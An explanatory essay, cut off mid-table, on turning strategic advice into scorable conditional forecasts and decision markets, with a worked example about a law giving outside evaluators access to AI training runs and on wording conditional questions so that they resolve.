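# Turning strategic questions into conditional forecasts and decision markets that can be scored

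## Why strategic advice is hard to score, and what forecasts add

A strategic question is a question about which course of action best serves a goal, usually with a long horizon and no agreed test of the answer. Examples include whether a government should license a new technology and where a research programme should put its money. The decision maker is the person or body that chooses the action, such as a minister, board or foundation. The adviser is the person or AI system that gives the decision maker forecasts or recommendations. Some years after the decision maker acts, usually nobody can tell whether the advice was good.

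Forecasts partly solve this problem. The advice "license the technology" contains no claim that anyone can check. But an adviser could also forecast that, if the licensing law passes, there is a 70 per cent chance of fewer than forty serious accidents in its first year. Anyone with the accident records could then score that forecast. Meteorologists worked out how to score such probabilities, psychologists ran contests between forecasters, and economists designed markets in which people bet on the results of decisions.

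### Three obstacles to checking advice

Strategic advice is hard to score partly because its outcomes come late. It may take ten or twenty years to find out whether a licensing regime works, and by then the minister has left office and much else has changed. Long horizons may also leave little skill to score, because forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments, in which many people put probabilities on the same events and the organisers scored them. According to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, the top performers in one tournament forecast events 400 days ahead about as accurately as ordinary participants forecast events 80 days ahead. In earlier tournaments with questions five years out, he found that hardly anyone did appreciably better than chance, and those who did were no better than a simple extrapolation.

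Only one option is ever tried, so a government that licenses a technology never sees how the same country would have fared without the licences. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed in that decade if Ronald Reagan had not been president in the 1980s. Conservatives thought it probably would have, while liberals thought it probably would not. The answers followed political ideology so closely that the question could have been used to measure it. Everybody knew that the Soviet Union had collapsed, but that could not settle a dispute about what would have happened without Reagan, and neither could waiting longer.

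The third obstacle is that decision makers tend to state their goals loosely. "Make the technology safe without choking it off", for example, sets two aims without specifying how much of one to give up for the other. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973) argued more broadly that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good, and that policies that respond to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". If they are right, scoring a whole policy makes no sense.

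*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes high-stakes policy debates as containing clashing predictions beneath the rhetoric, such as what happens if central bankers set interest rates too low or too high. Two economists may want the same inflation and employment and still disagree about what a rate rise would do. That part of their disagreement is about facts, so an outsider can score their predictions without deciding which policy is right.

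### Advice in quantity

These obstacles are old, but they matter more once a large language model (LLM) can write strategy papers faster than anyone can read them. An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) start from the premise that policymakers' attention is scarce. They advise treating a model's output as plausible but unverified until someone has compared it with original sources and tested it against human expertise. These checks will catch an invented statistic but won't show whether the recommended policy would work.

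Researchers often have to grade such advice against something other than results. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on real law proposals from the Romanian Senate by comparing their outputs with the official memoranda explaining each proposal. This measures how closely a model matches the officials' reasoning, so a model could match the memorandum perfectly on a law that later failed.

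There is some evidence that fluent strategic advice deserves suspicion. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested several leading models on seven basic business tensions, in what Levina says were thousands of simulations. The models mostly favoured differentiation over commoditization, augmenting workers over automating their jobs, and the long term over the short, whatever the company's circumstances. This sameness is a bad sign, because one answer is unlikely to suit every firm. But simulated firms have no later profits to check, so the study can't show how often the fashionable answer was wrong.

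### Probability forecasts and calibration

A probability forecast gives an event a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means the forecaster thinks it impossible and 1 means she is certain it will happen. A question is resolved when it is settled as yes, no or a number, by criteria fixed in advance. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt that a probability can apply to a unique event, such as a particular trade deal or impeachment. The usual reply is that the number is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the forecaster expects the event. A long series of such forecasts can still be accurate or inaccurate overall, even if each is about a different one-off event.

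One way forecasts can be good is by being well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for her other numbers. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an early example, a table of 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained on 7 per cent of the occasions when the stated chance was below 20 per cent, which is reasonably good, but on only half of those when the stated chance was 80 per cent or more. Rain was more common when the stated chance was higher, but the high forecasts were much too high, and a reader who knew the table could have corrected for that.

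Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a smaller set of ten forecasts that Brier also printed, it rained on three occasions. Someone who forecast a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten, but their forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### The Brier score

Brier complained that forecasters who knew how they would be scored sometimes reported the forecast they thought would score best instead of what they expected. He wanted a scoring rule that gave them no reason to do this. His score, in the form now common for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

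| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to look decisive, her score improves by 0.08 if the event happens but worsens by 0.32 if it doesn't, so her expected score is worse, at 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Reporting 0.5 out of caution is just as bad, because it scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

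The same holds for any belief. Write q for what the forecaster believes and p for what she reports. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on her report. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so she gets her best expected score, q(1 − q), by reporting honestly. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives this result as the reason the benchmark uses the score.

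A scoring rule is proper if it gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what she believes, provided the report does not affect the outcome. This guarantee can fail for an adviser, whose report often does affect the outcome because the decision maker acts on it. The plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, is not a proper rule. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting right and wrong calls never rewards a false report, but, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, the score depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same mark. The Brier score is *strictly* proper, meaning that any departure from the forecaster's belief makes her expected score worse.

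The Brier score also penalizes a forecaster who always says 0.3, because it rewards telling wet days from dry ones as well as getting the overall frequency right. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern score. On that scale, the actual ten forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant 0.3 would have scored a worse 0.42.

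A single event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If it happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores better than one of 0.7, even if 0.7 was the better-founded number. Over a hundred events that each had a 0.7 chance, the average Brier score, where lower is better, would be near 0.25 for someone who always said 0.9 and near 0.21 for someone who always said 0.7, so the second forecaster would probably come out ahead.

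### Contracts that pay a dollar

A prediction market also produces a probability, but through trade. The basic contract pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) give the standard interpretation in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, which is that a price of 0.30 dollars is a forecast of 30 per cent. This is because a trader who thinks the probability is 40 per cent will buy at that price and push it up, while one who thinks it is 20 per cent will sell and push it down. The interpretation is approximate, but Wang and Pfeiffer report that researchers do not regard the known caveats as critical for typical uses. A trader's profit is a less reliable guide to skill than the price is to probability. *Foresight Arena* points out that a trader can increase profits by staking large sums on near-certain events, whatever the quality of her forecasts.

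The useful version for strategy is the conditional contract. Suppose a contract pays 1 dollar if there are fewer than forty serious accidents in the first year of the licensing law, and is void if the law does not pass, in which case every buyer gets her stake back. The price is 60 cents, and a trader believes that the chance of so few accidents is 70 per cent if the law is in force. She expects to gain 10 cents if the law passes and to break even if it fails (ignoring interest on the money). Her overall expected gain is 5 cents if she gives the law an even chance of passing, and 1 cent if she gives it one chance in ten. Buying is worthwhile to her in both cases, because her view of the law's prospects changes the size of her expected gain but not whether it is positive. The price can therefore be read as a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome given that a stated condition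 holds. That probability does not necessarily show how much the law itself changes the chance of so few accidents.

A decision market is a set of such markets, one for each option. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) says he first posted the idea in April 1996. He reasons that information is valuable mainly when it informs a specific decision, so speculative markets should do the most good when they estimate the consequences of each choice. The idea is called futarchy when applied to government.

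### A forecast, a recommendation and a strategy

Advice can have several parts, though people speak of scoring it as one thing. In the licensing case, the adviser may have supplied a forecast (a 70 per cent chance of few accidents with the law, 50 per cent without it), a recommendation (pass the law) and a whole strategy for dealing with the technology.

The forecast is easy to score. Whichever option the government chooses, the probability conditional on that option resolves and gets a Brier score, and the other probability is void.

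The recommendation is harder to score. Suppose both probabilities are exactly right and the government only wants few accidents. Then passing the law is the correct choice, but the result will still be disappointing three times in ten. One year's result can't show whether the adviser was right, because nobody will observe the same year without the law. An outsider can immediately check whether the recommendation follows from the forecasts and the stated goal. Wang and Pfeiffer also mention schemes that ask a single expert for a recommendation and use scoring rules to align her interests with the asker's. These schemes need a result that both sides can measure and agree to base payment on, so a loosely stated goal is a problem for them too.

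A strategy includes a view of what the problem is, a list of options worth considering, an order of moves and some idea of what to do if the first move fails. No single event can show whether the whole strategy was right. Scoring the forecasts within it isn't enough either, because an adviser might forecast the results of five options accurately but miss a sixth that was better than all of them.

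### Checkability against relevance

Forecasts can be scored because their questions are narrow, which is also their weakness. Tetlock remarked that tournament questions must be rigorously resolvable, "which means they have to be micro", while the questions people want answered are large.

In the licensing example, the questions that are easier to resolve leave out more of what the government cares about. The government wants to know whether licensing will leave the country better off over a generation, which hardly anyone could resolve. Whether the technology will kill fewer people per year in ten years' time is easier to resolve, but that question ignores the benefits that licensing might hold back. The number of serious accidents on the register next year is easier still, but it may fall because firms have learned to under-report accidents, and a quiet first year is weak evidence about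 the risk of a rare disaster in the fifteenth.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. It is most extreme for their subject, threats to human survival, because the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, and by then the answers may be of no use. The trade-off is milder for a company choosing between two marketing campaigns. The company cares about sales, and sales figures arrive within months, so a question that can be checked can cover nearly everything the company wants to know. Most government policy questions are closer to the extreme case. Their answers can be slow to arrive, and claims about how things would have gone under an untried policy, Karger and colleagues write, "can never be objectively resolved".

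They propose a portfolio of questions. Some resolve cleanly but may not be relevant to the large issue, while others are clearly relevant but may never resolve cleanly. No scoring rule determines how much good scores on the small questions should count in favour of an adviser's answer to the large one, so someone must still decide that.

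## Breaking a strategic question into smaller questions

A recommendation such as "license the technology" rests on smaller claims, some of which will turn out true or false within a year or two. An analyst can find them in five steps:

1. Name the goal, in terms that let two people agree on whether things have got better or worse.
2. List the options, including doing nothing.
3. Write down the claims on which the advice depends.
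4. Order the claims into a tree, with the outcome that the decision maker cares about at the top and, beneath each claim, whatever would make it more or less likely.
5. Mark the questions whose answers would change the choice.

The options come before the claims because a claim matters to a decision only if it bears differently on different options.

### An invented example: evaluators in training runs

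In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, a government is deciding whether to require AI developers to give outside evaluators standing access to training runs. A training run is the process, often months long, in which a developer's computers adjust a model to fit its data. Standing access would let the evaluators, who do not work for the developer, test a model during training without asking permission each time.

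An AI adviser says yes, arguing that the requirement will make loss of control over AI less likely. Loss of control here means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them, who cannot stop or correct them. When asked for its reasons, the adviser gives several claims of quite different kinds.

| Claim | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will let evaluators run the tests they want | Forecast | The evaluators' own reports, within months |
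| Developers will find it easier to shut down their AI systems | Forecast | Incident records over two years |
| No leading developer will move its training abroad | Forecast | Where the developers train their models two years later |
| Slower releases are a price worth paying for lower risk | Value judgement | Nothing observable: the government has to decide |
| Without the evaluators, developers would have missed the flaws that the evaluators find | Claim that no observation would settle | Nobody sees the same training run without the evaluators |

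The adviser's main claim is that the requirement will make loss of control less likely. No observation in this country will settle that claim either, although evidence from elsewhere could make it more or less believable. Some sentences also mix different kinds of claim. For example, "Access will make AI safe enough" contains a forecast about risk and a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the analyst has to separate them before anyone can score the forecast.

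### Recombining the branches

Loss of control might come decades from now or never, so the analyst puts a nearer outcome, a shutdown failure, at the top of the tree. A shutdown failure occurs if, within two years of the government's decision, a leading developer decides to stop one of its AI systems and needs more than 24 hours to do it. How good a proxy this is for loss of control is a separate question.

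She then splits the future according to whether the evaluators get useful access, meaning that within six months they can run tests of their own choosing at every leading developer. The adviser gives a probability for each branch and a probability of a shutdown failure within each branch. The rule for putting these together is

P(outcome) = sum over branches of P(branch) × P(outcome given branch).

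The branches must cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 1. The analyst applies the rule once for each option.

| Option | Useful access | No useful access | Chance of a shutdown failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require access | 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Leave access voluntary | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21 | 0.24 |

On these numbers, the chance of a shutdown failure is 8 percentage points lower with the requirement. All of that difference comes from the evaluators being more likely to get useful access (0.7 instead of 0.3), because the adviser assumes that the chance of failure within each branch is the same whichever option the government picks. This is a strong assumption, since developers who give access voluntarily may also be more careful in other ways. The low figure of 0.10 would then partly reflect their care rather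 than the evaluators' work.

Thinking through the branches can also change a forecaster's estimate for the original question. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes a forecaster who first gives an outcome a 10 per cent chance. She then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Combining these estimates gives 13 per cent. Molly doesn't force the two figures to agree, because a gap between them suggests that the related event was worth considering. The forecaster can then split that event in the same way, and continue as long as the extra questions are informative.

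### Questions that would change the choice

A tree soon contains more questions than anyone wants to research. To pick out the important ones, the analyst needs to know how large a benefit would justify the requirement. Suppose the government decides that the requirement is worth its costs if it lowers the chance of a shutdown failure by at least 5 percentage points. That threshold is a value judgement, which the adviser can't derive from forecasts.

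The adviser's 8-point benefit is only slightly above the 5-point bar. If the chance of useful access under the requirement were below 0.55 instead of 0.7, the benefit would fall below 5 points and the government should leave access voluntary. It should also do so if useful access cut the chance of failure only from 0.30 to 0.20, because the benefit would then be 4 points. Both questions therefore deserve more research. By contrast, a sudden jump in AI capabilities might raise the chance of failure by ten points under either option. That would change the forecast substantially but wouldn't affect the choice if the bar stayed at 5 points.

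Forecasters often call this kind of question a *crux*. Molly ranks cruxes by how much information they carry about the outcome, so a question with no bearing on it scores zero. This ranking is useful for pruning a tree, but in the example it would rank the jump in capabilities highly, so the analyst still has to check each question against the options.

Molly also points out that people may need different trees. One person may see two questions as nearly redundant because both depend on, say, how competent the institutions are, while another thinks each is critical on its own. Molly suggests that people who disagree put their own probabilities on each other's trees, which should show whether they disagree about how likely an event is or about what follows from it.

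In a small contest that Molly helped run in 2023, people judged sub-questions from a language model more informative on average than those other people wrote. But *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the adviser can simply name its cruxes. The researchers had language models forecast the same event many times, looked for factual questions on which the separate forecasts disagreed, and compared these with the questions that a model had named in advance. For one basketball game, a model named free throws beforehand, but its forecasts actually differed over whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match.

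Across 59 basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the two lists overlapped less than they did after the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The shuffle shows how much two lists would overlap if they came from the same pool of questions, so the lower overlap means that the lists differ systematically, though they may still have some things in common. Missing information doesn't explain the difference in the basketball games, because the model that named the cruxes had read every report behind the forecasts.

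It therefore seems better to run the adviser several times on the evaluator question and compare its arguments than to ask it once for its cruxes. In the basketball data, five of the nine forecasts on a game were enough to find 61 per cent of the distinct cruxes that all nine revealed. But this method misses assumptions that every run shares. If every run assumes that developers will obey the law, the runs won't disagree about obedience, even if the whole recommendation depends on it.

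### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

People were splitting hard estimates into parts long before language models existed. In a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, a person works out an unfamiliar quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city, from parts that are easier to guess. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s and found that it tended to help when people had little idea of the total, but could make their estimates worse when they already had a good idea of it. Most of this work concerned quantities, so it is only a rough guide to forecasting events.

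Early tests on language models were not encouraging. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions. Asking the models to decompose the event worsened the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.007, and asking them to make a Fermi estimate worsened it by 0.008, though both differences could easily be chance. Asking them to use Bayesian reasoning, in which the model starts from a prior probability and updates it on the evidence, worsened the score by 0.030, which was too large to put down to chance.

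In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried a prompt written by experienced human forecasters. It told the model to list two or three related statements, estimate how likely the event would be if each were true, and then give a final forecast. This made the score worse by 0.023. But the prompt didn't tell the model to estimate how likely the statements were, or how likely the event would be if they were false. The model therefore never produced the numbers that the recombination rule needs, so the result is stronger evidence against this prompt than against trees in general.

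The most favourable result comes from a system that researched its sub-questions instead of only listing them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, randomly sampled 500 questions from a larger set about events in late 2025. For each one, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then used the sub-questions, their research and forecasts, and the ordinary research to make the final forecast. Its average Brier score was 0.132 with the sub-questions and 0.141 without them.

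This improvement is borderline, although Bosse and colleagues call it significant. When they repeatedly drew new samples from the same 500 questions, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4 per cent of the samples, just short of the customary 95. That version also used extra research that was at least two days fresher, so the sub-questions themselves may not have caused the improvement. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not (a fall from 0.091 to 0.083, where higher is better). The sub-questions seem to have corrected the overall level of the probabilities without helping the model tell likely events from unlikely ones.

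A fairer comparison would give the undivided question as much effort as the divided one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). They asked a GPT-5.1 forecaster each question along with several related ones, such as its opposite, the alternatives to it, and stricter or looser versions. They then trained a small model to revise the forecasts after reading all of them and the reasoning behind them. The Brier score improved by 9.3 per cent. It improved by 8.9 per cent when the small model instead received ten separate runs of the same question, and the difference between the two improvements was well within chance. Without the written reasoning, the improvement from related questions shrank to 2.7 per cent.

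So most of the benefit seems to come from reading more reasoning, whichever questions prompted it. This may not hold for strategic advice, because Yuan and colleagues used questions logically related to the original, while a tree like the one for evaluator access uses questions about possible causes. Good questions about causes might bring in evidence that ten attempts at the same question would miss.

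Their data also show a practical problem with recombination. They asked about each branch separately, and the probabilities often didn't add up to 1. The average squared gap was 0.22, equivalent to a total of about 1.47 or 0.53. The recombination rule gives meaningless results with such probabilities. Rescaling them to add up to 1 corrects the total but doesn't show which of them was wrong. Yuan and colleagues moved each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set, which improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. An analyst who finds such a gap should review the adviser's reasons before adjusting the probabilities.

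Even a correct formula can do worse than a model's overall judgement. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested two procedures on the same search results. In one, a language model updated a written summary of the evidence and stated a new probability after each search. In the other, a model rated how typical each finding would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and Bayes' rule combined the ratings. On 80 questions, the first procedure did better, with a Brier score of about 0.088, compared with about 0.117 for the best version of the second (70.4 and 65.7 on Murphy's own scale, where higher is better). The ratings were whole numbers from 0 to 10, so their coarseness may explain the gap as much as the explicit formula does.

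Breaking strategic advice into smaller questions lets outsiders score the parts. On this evidence, that is a better reason to do it than greater accuracy, which is a weak reason. If the evaluators do not get useful access, the government learns within six months that the adviser's forecast of 0.7 was on the wrong side of 0.5, long before it could learn anything from shutdown failures. The government can also see which of the adviser's probabilities it disagrees with.

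### Long chains of required steps

Mistakes in a tree with side-by-side branches have a fairly small effect on the result. If the chance of useful access under the requirement is really 0.6 instead of 0.7, the chance of a shutdown failure only moves from 0.16 to 0.18. Mistakes matter more in a chain of steps that must all happen, because the analyst multiplies the probabilities together.

Suppose the adviser argues that the requirement will prevent a particular disaster through five steps: the evaluators spot a flaw, they report it in time, the developer's managers take it seriously, they delay the release, and the repair works. If each step has a 0.8 chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. An adviser who puts each step at 0.7 gets 0.17, about half the right answer, even though each estimate is only 0.1 too low. Overestimates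 and underestimates would partly cancel, but if every estimate is too low, the proportional error grows with each step.

This is one reason why a long list of required steps can drive an estimate too low. If someone splits each of the five steps into two smaller ones, the total should stay at 0.33, so each of the ten smaller steps needs a probability of about 0.89. If the adviser is reluctant to go that high and gives each of them 0.8, the total falls to 0.11, even though only the level of detail has changed.

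Success may also come without these steps. For example, developers might fix a flaw before the evaluators arrive because they know someone is about to look. The product of the five probabilities is only the chance of success by the route through all five steps, so the analyst also has to include the chance of success by other routes. Simply adding the routes' probabilities can overestimate the total, because it double-counts any future in which two routes succeed.

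A subtler error is to multiply the chances of the steps as if they were independent. The correct chance of a chain is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Suppose that each of the five steps has a 0.9 chance if the evaluators have useful access and a 0.3 chance if they don't, and that the chance of useful access is 0.7. Taken alone, each step then has a chance of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, and multiplying five of these gives 0.19. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, because they all depend on access. Multiplying the steps separately for the cases with and without access gives 0.7 × 0.9⁵ + 0.3 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.41, which is more than twice as high.

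Treating related pieces of evidence as independent leads to overconfidence. Suppose the odds that a model has a flaw start out even, and three evaluators each report a test result that is four times as likely if the flaw is real. Treating the reports as independent multiplies the odds by 64 and makes the flaw about 98 per cent likely. If all three evaluators saw the same test, the odds should rise only fourfold, to 80 per cent. Search results often repeat one another like this. In Murphy's experiment, the explicit formula did best when it gave each finding about a third of its face value, although part of that discount was probably due to how rough the ratings were.

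## Wording conditional questions so that they resolve

A tree shows the analyst which forecasts to ask for, but not how to word them so that a stranger could settle them. In the evaluator example, one branch depends on whether evaluators can run tests they choose themselves. Suppose a developer permits every test but makes the evaluators wait eight weeks for each one. The adviser could honestly say that the evaluators had useful access, and a critic could honestly disagree.

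### The clarity test

The decision analyst Ron Howard proposed testing a question's wording by considering whether a clairvoyant could answer it. The clairvoyant knows every observable fact about the future, including what each newspaper will print and each instrument will read, but has no judgement of her own. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what anyone meant by it. In *Decision Analysis* (1988), Howard wrote that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about".

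Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which credit the test to Tetlock, give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does not easily pass. The clairvoyant could see everything the AI did, but someone would still have to tell her what counts as a goal. The guidelines suggest replacing a vague question with several specific ones. For example, a writer could ask whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies instead of whether it will decline as a world power.

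A question can pass the clairvoyant test and still be a bad one. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from a prediction market's newsletter, gives a hypothetical question about war with Venezuela in which "war" includes an attack on any ship that has left the country. The clairvoyant could answer it easily, but a yes would not mean there was a war as most people understand the word.

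### The parts of a conditional question

Developers can keep shutdown failures to themselves, so the analyst also wants an outcome that outsiders can check. She chooses break-ins by AI agents, which are AI systems that act on computers as well as producing text. Her two questions differ only in the condition:

- If the access law is in force on 30 June 2027, will an official body confirm by 31 December 2028 that a developer's AI agent gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems?
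- If the access law is not in force on 30 June 2027, will an official body confirm the same thing by the same date?

Forecasting opens on 1 January 2027. The small print covers the rest.

| Part | Wording in the example |
|---|---|
| Condition | On 30 June 2027, a law requires every developer on a published list to give outside evaluators standing access to training runs. A law that parliament has passed but that does not yet apply does not count. |
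| Outcome | An agent run by a listed developer entered another organisation's systems without permission. |
| Deadlines | The break-in happens on or after 1 July 2027, and the confirmation comes by 31 December 2028. |
| Source | A published finding by the national cyber security agency, its successor, or a court. |
| Borderline cases | A break-in during a test that the target agreed to does not count. A break-in that a customer ordered does. A finding that a break-in was "likely" does not. |
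| Void rule | The question whose condition turns out false is void. |

The condition's deadline comes before the outcome period so that, before any break-in can count, everyone knows which question applies. But if the law comes into force in October 2027, it misses the deadline and the pair resolves as if there were no law, even though the law applies for 15 of the outcome period's 18 months. The analyst can accept this or void both questions if the law changes during the period, but voiding them would lose more data.

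The source used to settle a question needs as much care as the event. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column, describes a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. Kalshi, the company that ran it, had promised to use a major news outlet's figure. The *New York Times* published one figure that night and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi kept to the first. In another case, the market platform Polymarket relied on a research institute's maps to decide whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. Hours before the deadline, someone at the institute altered the map to show a capture that had not happened, and Polymarket resolved the question as yes. Relying on a single source makes a question easy to settle, but it also lets one person's mistake or fraud settle it wrongly. The analyst could reduce this risk by requiring that a finding remain unchanged for thirty days before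 it settles the question.

Requiring confirmation also has a drawback, because a break-in that nobody confirms counts as a no. The headline should therefore include the word "confirm". In its checklist for approving questions, Metaculus warns against headlines that claim more or less than the criteria do. Under its guidelines, only Metaculus staff can resolve questions, so that authors cannot settle their own. The adviser should not settle these questions either.

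Metaculus voids the forecast whose condition fails (*Introducing Conditional Pairs*, 2023), but a market could settle it differently. *A Taxonomy of Event-Linked Perpetual Futures* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists several alternatives, including paying a fixed amount or the last price before the condition failed. A fixed payout moves money between traders arbitrarily, and paying the last price gives traders a reason to manipulate it. The definition of a conditional probability doesn't determine which rule to use, so the question writer has to state the rule in advance.

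### The Venezuela dispute

On 3 January 2026, the United States bombed Venezuela and sent in special forces, who captured President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the United States would "run" the country. Traders on Polymarket had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year, and many who had bet yes thought they had won.

Polymarket's rules, however, defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". According to Quartz, the company said Trump's statement was not enough to turn a mission to capture one man into an invasion. The contract's price fell below 5 cents on the dollar, and some traders accused Polymarket of changing the bet after the fact. Astral Codex Ten treats the case as an honest ambiguity in the rules.

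The rule fails the clarity test because it depends on intent. Even if the clairvoyant reported where every soldier stood and what every official said, people would still disagree about what the operation was for. A rule that required American troops to hold a Venezuelan town for three days would have been easier to apply, but further from what some traders meant by an invasion.

No writer can foresee every case, so someone eventually has to choose between a question's literal wording and its purpose. *Systematizing Epistemics* includes the suggestion that intent should guide resolution when ambiguity remains, so a note on the question's purpose is useful. Forecasters who studied the literal wording may still feel cheated. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a case that ended better, a 2016 bet about restaurants regularly selling cultured meat. By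 late 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter settled the dispute and tightened the terms. For the access law, the analyst can state the purpose beforehand (to learn whether developers are losing control of their agents) and name an arbiter who has no stake in the adviser's score.

### What void forecasts cost

If the access law has a 30 per cent chance of being in force by the deadline, the law question has a 70 per cent chance of being void. To get 50 scored forecasts, the analyst would need to ask roughly 167 questions about laws with similar prospects.

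If the forecasts concern only one law and it fails, none of the forecasts of what would happen if it passed can be scored, even if a thousand people made them. The question about what happens without the law does resolve, but its outcome is little evidence of whether the adviser understood the law.

Voids also discourage traders from correcting a bad market price. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the market price implies a 30 per cent chance of a break-in with the law, while a trader agrees with the adviser that the chance is 20 per cent. She can pay 70 cents for a contract that returns a dollar if there is no confirmed break-in, and that she values at 80 cents. But the trade is void without the law, which has only a 30 per cent chance, so her expected gain is 3 cents instead of 10.

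Her 70 cents could instead earn interest of, say, 4 per cent a year. If the market returns void stakes on 30 June, her money is tied up for six months with probability 0.7 and for two years with probability 0.3. On average she gives up about 2.7 cents of interest, so correcting a ten-point error in the price is barely worthwhile. If the market holds all stakes until the end of 2028, she gives up about 5.6 cents and is better off not trading. Returning stakes promptly therefore makes the price more accurate.

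The Manifold newsletter makes the same complaint about a bet that runs to 2030, is priced at 50 per cent, and has an even chance of being voided. It concludes that the bet isn't worth making for a trader who puts the probability at 80 per cent, but the choice is closer than that suggests. Her expected gain is 30 per cent of her stake, compared with about 22 per cent from five years of savings at 4 per cent, though she also has a one-in-ten chance of losing her whole stake.

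### Nearer conditions and similar decisions elsewhere

One way to void fewer forecasts is to choose a condition that is more likely to be met and will be settled sooner. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a parliamentary committee will approve the access law by March, and that half of the laws it approves come into force by the deadline. A question conditional on the committee's approval has only a 40 per cent chance of being void, and everyone will know by March whether it is.

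But forecasts on this question reveal less about the law's effect. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a confirmed break-in at 0.20 with the law and 0.40 without it. If the committee's approval has no effect except through the law, the chance is 0.30 with approval, halfway between the two, and 0.40 without approval. The gap that interests the government shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10.

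The analyst could also ask about similar laws in many places. If twenty countries each have a 30 per cent chance of passing one, about six of the law questions should resolve, so the adviser gets some scores even if the government at home does nothing. This works less well if governments copy one another, because most of the laws may then pass or fail together. The same developers also operate in many countries, so a single break-in could settle all twenty questions unless each one counts only agents run in that country. A good forecast about the average law may also be a poor guide to an unusual one.

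### Joint questions

A joint question asks whether two things will both happen, such as the law being in force and an official body confirming a break-in. It always resolves, because if the law fails the answer is no. Together with a forecast for the law itself, it gives the conditional forecast:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Here A is a confirmed break-in and B is the law being in force. If the adviser gives B a chance of 0.30 and A and B together a chance of 0.06, the chance of a confirmed break-in if the law is in force is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20.

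Separate forecasts for the law and for a break-in don't determine the chance of a break-in given the law. On the adviser's numbers, the chance of the law is 0.30 and the overall chance of a break-in is 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.34. Those two figures alone are consistent with any chance of a break-in given the law, from 0 to 1. The joint forecast also allows a quick check on the adviser, since it can never be higher than the forecast for the law.

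Dividing by a small number causes the problem. The table shows the effect of a joint forecast that is 0.01 too high when the correct conditional forecast is 0.20.

| Chance of the law | Correct joint forecast | Conditional forecast after the error |
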